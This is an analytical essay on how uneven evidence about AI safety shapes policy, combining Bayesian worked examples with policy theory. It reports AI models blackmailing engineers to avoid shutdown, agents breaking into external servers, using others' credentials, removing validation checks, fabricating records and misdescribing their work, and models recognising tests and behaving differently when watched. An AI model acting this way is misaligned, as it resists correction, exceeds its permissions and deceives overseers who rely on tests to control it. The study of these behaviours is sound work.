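# Whether uneven evidence about AI safety pushes policy toward alarm or complacency

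## The evidence asymmetry and four answers about its effect

Evidence about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from developers' tests before release, outside researchers' tests, and public use. Sometimes people see a model do something harmful, such as deceive its user or break into a computer. Often, a test or a period of use produces a clean result, meaning that nobody saw a failure. A demonstrated failure is concrete and persuasive, while a clean result is undramatic and doesn't rule out a danger that the testers missed. This difference in persuasive force is the evidence asymmetry. Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to release, delay, restrict or ignore a system based on this uneven evidence, and observers disagree about the direction in which the asymmetry affects their decisions.

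### Blackmail in the test, then none

*Teaching Claude why*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes both kinds of evidence about one behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put models from many developers into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone.

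A single recorded case of blackmail shows that the model can blackmail under those conditions. No number of well-behaved runs afterwards changes that, and anyone can describe the case in a sentence. A perfect score on a safety test shows much less, because the test covers only the scenarios the testers wrote. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that its audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

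One reason for doubt is that a developer can train a model for the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on artificial temptations resembling those in the evaluation. Its score had improved more than its overall behavior, since in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic now prefers training material that looks nothing like the test, such as conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, because the resulting improvements are more likely to carry over to other situations.

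Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt the perfect scores. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Haiku often remarked during the blackmail scenarios that they looked like tests, so Anthropic withheld the full results, writing that "we do not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real extreme situations. Haiku's score, which Anthropic itself distrusted, is the first in the run of perfect scores. Researchers also found other failures when they tested other situations. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

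By November 2026, a very good score could itself arouse suspicion. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's newest model through a set of tasks that tempt a model to cheat, and found a cheating rate of about zero on almost all of them. The few remaining cases first looked like errors by the automatic graders, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming numbers that differed from the ones in its code. In one task, adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work by one tester, who calls it "very tentative".

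This kind of discounting has no obvious stopping point. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) but showed more evaluation awareness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi replied that tests grow more misleading over time, "so similar scores indicate we are losing ground". He may well be right, but no score could reassure a reader who reasons this way about every score, and this is a large part of why clean results persuade so few people who are already worried.

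Demonstrated failures can also mislead, because they prove that a behaviour is possible but may badly overstate how common it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation, whether correctly or not, moved the score substantially up or down. The test and real cases were approximately matched, and the study covered only six models.

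### Alarm, complacency and the trouble with hindsight

Policy overreacts or underreacts relative to a proportionate response, which is the action that the evidence and the stakes warranted at the time of the decision. Alarm here means a stronger policy response than that, and complacency means a weaker one. Both words describe what governments and companies do, not how people feel, so a policy can be complacent even when the public is frightened.

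Outcomes are a poor guide to which of these happened. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%. If the chance is 5%, a sensible government takes the precaution, even though the loss would never have come in nineteen out of twenty such cases. The warnings in those nineteen cases are false alarms, meaning that no harm follows them, but it was right to give every one. A false alarm is therefore not necessarily alarm in the sense above.

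Luck can also make a bad decision look good. People easily count a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, as a success. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and judged by their results, all nine decisions to launch would have looked good. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

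A policy has to be judged by what the decision-makers knew, or could have found out, at the time. This is hard with AI because informed people's probability estimates differ by large factors, so one honest analyst can call a rule proportionate while another calls it alarmed. In many cases, the standard for judging a policy will be a range.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials planning ahead face the same difficulty, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work or do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm in the meantime. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel with nominees from more than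 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policy.

Rules based on computing power show the drawback of acting early. Some current regimes impose extra duties on a developer according to how much computing power went into training a model. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting also has a drawback, because major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve from month to month. A legislature that waits for proof about one generation of models will probably be regulating a later one.

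Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence lags. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output. Test results before release do not predict how a model behaves afterwards, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". AI companies hold much of the relevant information, including what went wrong during development, and publish little of it. Some evidence is arriving, however. At the report's launch, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told Transformer that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and named deception and cheating among the behaviours that researchers had begun to observe (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

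The dilemma as stated allows for either error, and the report does not estimate which one governments commit more often. Other writers' positions on this fall into four groups.

### Toward alarm

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. By September, company heads were asking for federal intervention, and Townhall, a conservative American site, listed proposals ranging from a ban on AI that exceeds human intelligence to mandatory "kill switches". Critics of this "rogue AI" scare think vivid incidents and company warnings together cause panic, which leads to bad laws.

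In their account, the public mistook an engineering lapse for a machine revolt. Akhil Verghese, founder of the software company Krazimo, told Townhall that the models "did exactly what they were told to do" and had lacked adequate containment. On the same account, costly federal rules would benefit the largest companies, which could afford to comply and could cite their compliance as a defense in later lawsuits. The rules would weigh most on small firms and on open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. Drawing on a *New York Post* investigation, Hussain (2026) goes further in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* and suspects an orchestrated campaign.

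Hussain's chronology counts against that suspicion, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the incident five days before OpenAI did. The charge about motive is also weaker than it sounds, because a company can profit from a true warning. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers because its test environment failed to contain it is a hazard, whether the agent or the engineers are to blame.

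The argument does not need a conspiracy, though. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, objects to rushed regulation, arguing that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or national security. He would rely mainly on existing law, with modifications, and cites in support both Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden and wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Existing liability law, however, works by tracing a harm to somebody's choice, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that it can do so easily where developers, application builders and users all contributed to the result.

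A Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, takes a milder position. It finds that the incidents "argue for prudence more than panic", but still calls on Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clarify liability and fund government testing. Part of its case for calm is that newer models often beat older ones on safety benchmarks, but evaluation awareness undermines good results of this kind.

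Some critics of the panic worry about too little regulation rather than too much. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) calls talk of doomsday a misdirection from a deadlier problem, which is that American public-interest regulators "no longer function". If he is right, alarm about one danger can coexist with complacency about many others, and may even increase it.

### Toward complacency

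Casper and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They concede that nobody wants to be against evidence, but argue that demanding proof of harm systematically neglects the risks that are hard to document. They were responding, in early 2025, to several calls for "evidence-based AI policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill directed at future risks from advanced models, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors had argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

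They trace this to how evidence about AI is produced. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company patched it and never published a report on the causes. Researchers study what they can measure, so a language model's openly bigoted remarks get more attention than its subtler associations. Harms without precedent leave no record until they happen. Industry funds or employs much of the field. Lawyers also routinely advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, in case an opposing attorney later finds the memo. A company's records may therefore show no dangers only because nobody was willing to document them.

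The historical parallels are tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues print three unsigned quotations and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress on smoking in 1965, another from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time", and the last from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but the resemblance proves less than it seems to, because in both parallels the doubted danger turned out to be real. A fair sample would also include dangers that people rightly doubted in much the same words.

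Their proposal is more careful than their rhetoric. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They grant that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen evidence-seeking goals, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had at least partly met fourteen of the fifteen, and Britain had met one by having a national AI institute.

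They anticipate two objections. The first is about burden, and they reply that the largest developers have already voluntarily promised the most onerous items. The second is that reports will lead to heavier rules later. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded someone, and that a democracy should not want protection from information.

This brings them closer to their opponents than either side's tone suggests. Bommasani's group reserved its high standard for highly committal policy, and it too favoured incident reporting and a registry, without saying what regulators should do about them. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether a duty to report counts as a commitment that needs proof first. Opinion on that question has moved toward disclosure. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from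 many countries jointly ask policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from leading developers.

The critics of panic accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain rules, while these critics accuse the same industry of demanding proof to avoid them. Both accusations can be true, either of different companies or of one company facing different bills.

### Alternation

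The headline of Hussain's article describes AI companies as "crying wolf", but the article does not discuss what the fable implies about later warnings. In the fable, villagers stop responding after false alarms, and then the wolf arrives. Psychologists call this drop in response the cry-wolf effect. Applied to policy, it suggests a cycle in which an incident causes alarm, the predicted disaster does not follow, disappointment turns into fatigue, and officials dismiss the next warning even if it is better founded. On this account, alarm helps to cause the complacency that follows it.

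The asymmetry would drive such a cycle because failures strengthen the response quickly, while clean results persuade hardly anyone. Clean results should weaken the response gradually as they accumulate, but it weakens instead because people get bored, which is not evidence of safety. Tests that overstate misbehaviour, as the one that Hsu and Arnesen studied appears to have done, would add to the reported failures that drive the cycle.

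Bengio told Transformer that the more evidence of risk builds up, the more optimistic he becomes about countries working together. He expects a ratchet, in which each new finding adds to the last, rather than the cycle. Attention to ordinary news fades too, so a decline in attention after an incident would not by itself favour the cycle over the ratchet. Only the cycle implies that people respond less to a second warning than they would have if they had never heard the first.

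### Interests decide

Perhaps evidence has little effect on policy. On this view, business interests, elections and rivalry between states decide policy, and people cite evidence afterwards to justify it. Hussain leans towards this view when he describes the dispute over rogue AI as a fight about "who gets to define safety, what counts as evidence, and whose standards prevail". So do Casper and colleagues when they treat some calls for evidence as a pretext for delay.

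The most familiar reason for continuing AI development whatever the tests show is competition with China. Mint's *AI race* rejects the argument that if Silicon Valley does not build these systems first, "someone else—likely China—will". Most evidence about safety does not weaken that argument, because a more dangerous technology can seem like a stronger reason to build it first. According to Bengio and colleagues, a country has less reason to adopt safety measures that slow development if it believes that its rivals have not adopted them, and a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to one that does not. They write that such incentives "persist even when evidence is available".

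In this light, the agreement between Trump and Khan looks like weaker evidence for Lind's view that existing law is enough. Each responded to the same summer's incidents with an approach they already favored. Trump, a friend of the technology industry, promised not to "hinder or stifle" its growth, while Khan, known for her antitrust cases against the industry, wanted prosecutors to charge companies and their chief executives.

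The weakness of this claim is that interests are easy to find after the fact. A desire for revenue can explain why a company releases a risky model, and a desire for a reputation for care, or for rules that would hurt its rivals, can explain why it holds one back, as OpenAI did in September 2026. The claim is empty unless someone identifies each party's interests beforehand and predicts what that party will do.

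### What would tell the answers apart

| Answer | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Toward alarm | Binding rules follow an incident quickly, go further than the facts then available supported, and cost small developers more than large ones | Incidents pass without binding rules, or new rules fall mainly on the companies that gave the warnings |
| Toward complacency | Officials or companies cite missing proof, or a clean test, when they drop a precaution that the stakes already justified | Governments act on serious risks before anyone has documented harm, or impose reporting duties without waiting for a disaster |
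| Alternation | After a scare without harm, the response to the next comparable warning is weaker, though nothing new suggests that the systems are safer | Each incident leaves attention and rules at a higher level, and they stay there |
| Interests decide | Decisions match interests that an observer listed in advance, whichever way the evidence points | Companies or governments accept a serious cost because of new evidence, against the interest they started with |

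Whether an observation counts as evidence of alarm or complacency depends on the standard used to judge the policy. A law passed quickly is not necessarily an overreaction, and a veto that cites missing proof may have been correct. Alternation between alarm and complacency is easier to check in one respect, because a series of polls or votes can show change over time, but someone still has to establish that the warnings were comparable.

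The historical record is also biased in a way that tabulating cases can't correct. A precaution that works prevents the event that would have justified it, so it later looks like an overreaction, while a gamble that succeeds looks like good sense. Both distortions make past policy seem more alarmist than it was, whereas disasters make it seem more complacent because people investigate them at length.

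## What failures and clean tests should do to belief and action

Past decisions are hard to judge because people disagree about what the odds were at the time. An invented case with known odds avoids this problem and shows how far a failure or a clean result should move someone's estimate of danger, and when the new estimate should change what they do.

### One test with two outcomes

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning it would do serious harm in ordinary use. This starting estimate is called the prior. Dangerous models fail the developer's only safety test half the time. Safe models fail it 5% of the time, perhaps because of an odd scenario or a faulty grader. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability using new evidence, gives the new estimate after either result.

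Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. On the test, 100 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones would fail. Dangerous models make up 100 of the 140 failures, so a failure raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 71%. They also make up 100 of the 860 passes, so a pass lowers that chance from 20% to about 12%.

The failure raises the estimate by 51 points, while the pass lowers it by only 8, because the two results have different likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. For a failure the ratio is 50% to 5%, or 10. For a pass it is 50% to 95%, or slightly more than a half. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a failure turns odds of 1 to 4 into 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%. People can therefore reasonably find a failure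 more persuasive than a pass, because in this test it is much stronger evidence.

This asymmetry doesn't bias the developer's estimate on average, because failures are also much rarer than passes. The developer will see a failure 14% of the time and a pass 86% of the time, and the two new estimates, weighted by those frequencies, average to exactly the original 20%. The same rule holds for any test. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes it as a balance between a small chance of strong evidence one way and a large chance of weak evidence the other way. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) concludes that merely thinking about possible results should not change the prior. A developer who expects testing to leave it more worried on average should already be more worried.

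*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, describes a related result. Strong evidence that an effect exists is much easier to find than strong evidence that it doesn't, but if the prior is 50%, evidence favours the truth equally on average in both cases. For example, if a developer starts with a 50% prior and runs the same safety test, its estimate that the model is dangerous will average about 63% if the model is dangerous, and its estimate that the model is safe will also average about 63% if the model is safe.

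So bias has to come from somewhere else. Either people give a result the wrong weight, or they see only some of the results.

### Treating a pass as the mirror image of a failure

Someone who knows that a failure multiplies the odds of danger by ten may assume that a pass divides them by ten. A pass would then lower their estimate from 20% to about 2%, when the test justifies lowering it only to 12%. If they misread passes this way but read failures correctly, their estimate will average 12% across the possible results, so testing alone lowers it by an average of 8 points and pushes them toward complacency.

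The opposite mistake is to ignore passes because they are dull. A reader who does this stays at 20% after a pass and rises to 71% after a failure. The average is 27%, above the original 20%, so the reader drifts toward alarm.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained a model called o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. They then counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%, roughly a thirtyfold drop. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often a dangerous model would also score 0.4% after such training. The experiment did not measure that, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model became thirty times less likely to be dangerous. OpenAI also warned that rare but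 serious failures remained, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the figures.

### One failure out of how many tests?

Now suppose the developer runs ten independent tests of the same kind, and a journalist learns only that the model "failed a safety test". A dangerous model is almost certain to fail at least one of the ten. A safe model has about a 40% chance of doing so, because its small chance of failing each test adds up over ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.5 rather than 10, and the estimate should rise to about 38%, not 71%.

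The full record could be reassuring. If the model failed exactly one test and passed nine, the estimated probability that it is dangerous should drop below 1%, because a dangerous model would typically have failed about five. The journalist's report would be true, but it would lead readers to raise their estimate when they should lower it.

Selecting results works just as well for a developer that wants good news. Nearly every model, dangerous or not, will pass at least one of ten tests, so if the developer can choose which result to publish, an announcement that the model "passed a safety test" leaves the estimate at 20%. This arithmetic underlies Casper and colleagues' complaint about selective disclosure.

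Safety researchers look for failures on purpose, so uneven evidence is hard to avoid. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how researchers give a model a goal and access to sensitive information, then add competing instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to escape oversight. It calls the findings "understandably jarring" but easy to misread. OpenAI goes further with auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. Developers need these findings to fix the model, but estimating how often such failures happen also requires the number of attempts.

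The number of attempts matters less when the failure is extreme. If no safe model would ever do a certain thing, one confirmed case shows that the model is unsafe, even if it took a million attempts to find. Much of the argument about the break-ins of 2026 is about whether a safe model would ever have done the same. Someone who thinks any capable agent would have left a badly built test environment will assign the incident a modest likelihood ratio, while someone who thinks a safe agent would have stopped will assign it an enormous one.

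### A model that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make both passes and failures less informative. Suppose dangerous models often notice they are being tested and behave well, so they fail only 10% of the time instead of 50%, while safe models still fail 5% of the time. Of the 1,000 imagined models, 20 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones would fail. The estimated chance that a model is dangerous would be about 19% after a pass, barely below where it started, and only about 33% after a failure.

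Doubt about whether the model knew it was being tested applies to a failure as well as a clean result, unless the failure is of the extreme kind that safe models never produce. People usually discount only the clean result and still treat a failure on the same test as though it meant 71%.

In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist described reading a safety report, the system card for Claude Opus 4, whose evidence had a likelihood ratio near one. nostalgebraist kept asking, if the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but says that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the system card.

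More tests of the same kind may not help either. Ten passes on the original test would lower the estimate from 20% to about 0.04% if the tests are independent. But suppose that, if the model is dangerous, there is an even chance it can recognise every test and imitate a safe model perfectly. Then no number of passes can lower the estimate below about 11%, because passes are evidence only against the dangerous models that can't do this. To lower it further, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of real use or measurements of the model's internal workings.

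Some readers don't just discount a perfect score but take it as a bad sign, which can be coherent. If dangerous models hide so well that they fail only 1% of the time, while safe ones make clumsy mistakes more often, then a pass raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to just under 21%. But a failure would then have to lower it to about 5%. Anyone who takes a perfect score as a bad sign should therefore accept that a few failures would have been reassuring. Treating both results as alarming breaks the rule that expected evidence balances out.

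### Measurements of evaluation awareness

By late 2026, researchers had measured fairly well whether models can recognise tests. They knew much less about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which the calculation above depends on.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, some of each kind, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Anthropic's scores rose from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

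These figures depend on the method used. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A fixed list of questions suited to one model made others look up to 8 points less perceptive than they were. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one by itself. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

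Models may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six smaller models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Each had an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did contain one. Part of the signal may reflect the style of benchmark questions rather than anything like a belief about being tested. Even so, a tester who counts only explicit remarks could easily miss most cases of test recognition.

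Anthropic uses these internal signals on its own models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot adjust the other results. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic has also conceded in a risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found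 the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously remarked on a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. But an obviously staged request may provoke both the remark and the refusal, without one causing the other. Experiments that intervene directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which raising or lowering a model's awareness changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It cites another in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.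 According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

Peralice's result is the closest to the worked example. Adding a line about a benchmark cut a model's cheating about fivefold, which matches the assumption above. But the result comes from one task, and the line hardly affected the previous model, so the assumption would have been badly wrong for that model.

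The study by Hsu and Arnesen, in which models did worse in a test than in real work, suggests a different adjustment. The models' reasoning identified the situation as a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones. How the models interpreted the test's purpose, which was to measure whether they heeded warnings, mattered more. When a model correctly identified this purpose, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material.

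A test that confuses models in this way makes safe ones fail more often. If safe models failed the example's test 25% of the time instead of 5%, and dangerous ones still failed half the time, a failure would raise the estimate to only 33%, the same as when dangerous models hide. A pass would still lower it to 14%, nearly as far as before. Evaluation awareness can therefore undermine clean results, alarming results or both, depending on which models it affects, and the published measurements don't yet show which models those are.

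### Zero failures in a thousand trials

Besides whether a model is dangerous at all, developers want to know how often a particular failure will happen if it never appeared in testing. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they haven't yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use a simple formula known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*.

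If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*, which gives a rate very close to 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

A model that behaves well in 1,000 trials could therefore still fail in up to 0.3% of cases, or about 3,000 times in a million uses. A developer who wants the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million needs about three million clean trials. This is partly why users can find a failure in the first week even after a company has tested a model honestly and at length.

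The rule also requires conditions that AI tests seldom meet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists them as independent trials and a constant probability. A thousand variations on one scenario are not really independent, and a model that behaves differently outside tests doesn't have a constant failure rate. The true limit on the failure rate in ordinary use may then be much higher than 3/*n*, or the trials may set no limit at all.

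People can also easily misuse the rule to justify alarm, because 3/*n* is an upper limit, not a prediction, and the true rate may be zero. Estimating the likely rate requires a prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. After 1,000 clean trials, one standard prior gives an expected 1,000 failures in a million uses and another gives about 500. The paper concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and warns that using the upper limit to be on the safe side may backfire in later decisions.

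Assuming the worst about a clean record can backfire when comparing models. Suppose one model has failed 10 times in 1,000 trials and another has a clean record over 100 trials. Someone who compares the first model's known rate of 1% with the second's 95% upper limit of 3% will prefer the model that failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. If two safeguards each had a true failure rate at the upper limit, the chance that both would show clean records is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. An analyst who assumes both rates are that high is being much more cautious than the label "95%" suggests.

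### When a warning is worth acting on

Whether to act depends on what is at stake as well as on the estimated danger. When a harm would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, as in the earlier $1 million case, the precaution is worth taking once the chance of harm exceeds 1%.

The estimates in the worked example were 20% before any test, 71% after a failure and 12% after a pass. All three are far above the 1% threshold, so the developer should take the precaution whatever the result. Even someone who misreads the pass and ends up at 2% would still take it. A misreading changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the correct estimate and the mistaken one.

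When the harm would cost 20 times as much as the precaution, for example, the threshold is 5%. The person who takes a pass to mean 2% will err toward complacency by dropping a precaution that the correct figure of 12% justifies. If the precaution is very expensive, such as cancelling a product, the harm might cost only twice as much, and the threshold is 50%. The person who hears about one failure in ten tests and reads it as 71% will err toward alarm by cancelling the product, which the correct figure of 38% doesn't justify. Neither mistake is likely to change the decision when the precaution is cheap and the harm is grave, as with a duty to report incidents. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that such duties need less proof than restrictions do.

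A low threshold also means that most justified alarms can be false, as many as 99 in 100 when the threshold is 1%. An honest shepherd who called out at every 1% chance of a wolf would be wrong nearly as often as the boy in the fable, who was lying. People who treat a single false alarm as an embarrassment are in effect asking for warnings only when harm is almost certain, which would mean skipping many worthwhile precautions.

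A forecaster who exaggerates also produces a long run of false alarms, and telling that forecaster from an accurate one takes more evidence than most critics have. Suppose a forecaster has issued 20 separate warnings, each giving a 5% chance of harm, and no harm has followed. An accurate forecaster would have such a record 36% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 warnings with no harm to cast serious doubt on a claimed 5%, and about 300 for a claimed 1%. Keeping and scoring track records would help, but only if people state probabilities when they issue warnings.

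### Contested priors, unknown error rates and risky precautions

The example has a definite answer because it assumes a definite prior. Informed people disagree about the prior for AI, and one test result does not resolve that disagreement.

| Estimate before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |

A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a failure is still less worried than someone who starts at 20% and sees a pass, even though both have read the results correctly. If the threshold for acting is 1%, the test matters most to the sceptic, who should act after a failure but not after a pass. The other two should act either way.

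The test's error rates are uncertain too. To find out how often dangerous models fail a test, researchers would need models they already know are dangerous. The nearest substitute is a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a hidden flaw so they can see whether a test exposes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes one such experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during the test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but a flaw that researchers put in may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

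The simple threshold also applies only if the precaution works perfectly and is itself safe. Delaying a model may keep a useful tool from doctors or from people defending computer networks, and a pause by a careful company may give the lead to a careless one. False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings, as the cry-wolf effect suggests. Suppose a precaution is certain to do a hundredth as much damage as the harm it is meant to prevent, has a 5% chance of causing another harm just as serious, and prevents the original one only half the time. The threshold is then the sum of 1% and 5%, divided by one half, which is 12%. A pass leaves the developer's estimate just below that, at 11.6%, so the developer should now take the precaution after a failure and drop it after a pass.

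## Why governments overreact and underreact

Officials can read a test result correctly and still respond too strongly or too weakly, because they work in institutions that are slow to act and answer to people who notice some mistakes much more than others. Political scientists have several explanations for disproportionate responses. Some predict overreaction and others underreaction.

### Long neglect, then a rush

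Punctuated equilibrium is the idea that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, attribute both phases to limited attention. Governments have plenty of information, because lobbies, agencies and think tanks compete to supply it. A fully rational government would weight each indicator by its reliability and relevance, combine them into an index, and adjust policy whenever the index moved. Real officials focus on one or two indicators and neglect the rest. The neglected problems grow until officials can no longer ignore them and scramble to catch up.

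One of their examples is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information pointing to problems there but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters showed photographs.

Institutions add to the delay because opponents can use vetoes and procedure to hold up the response to a weak signal. As the signal gets stronger, their resistance becomes easier to overcome, and some of them may join a growing push for a larger response than the signal justifies. In one simple version of the model, the response grows with the cube of the signal, so a signal twice as strong produces a response eight times as large. Weak signals then get almost no response and strong ones get too much, so the same process produces both complacency and alarm.

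Jones and Baumgartner studied annual changes in categories of United States federal spending between 1947 and 2003. If officials responded in proportion to many separate indicators, the changes should form a bell curve, because sums of many independent influences usually do. Instead, there were far more tiny changes and huge changes than in a bell curve. Other researchers found the same pattern in British and German national budgets and in the spending of Texas school districts. Jones and Baumgartner also reproduced it by adding up five made-up indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. The total followed a bell curve when all five had equal weight, but it had too many tiny and huge values for a bell curve when one indicator had 80% of the weight.

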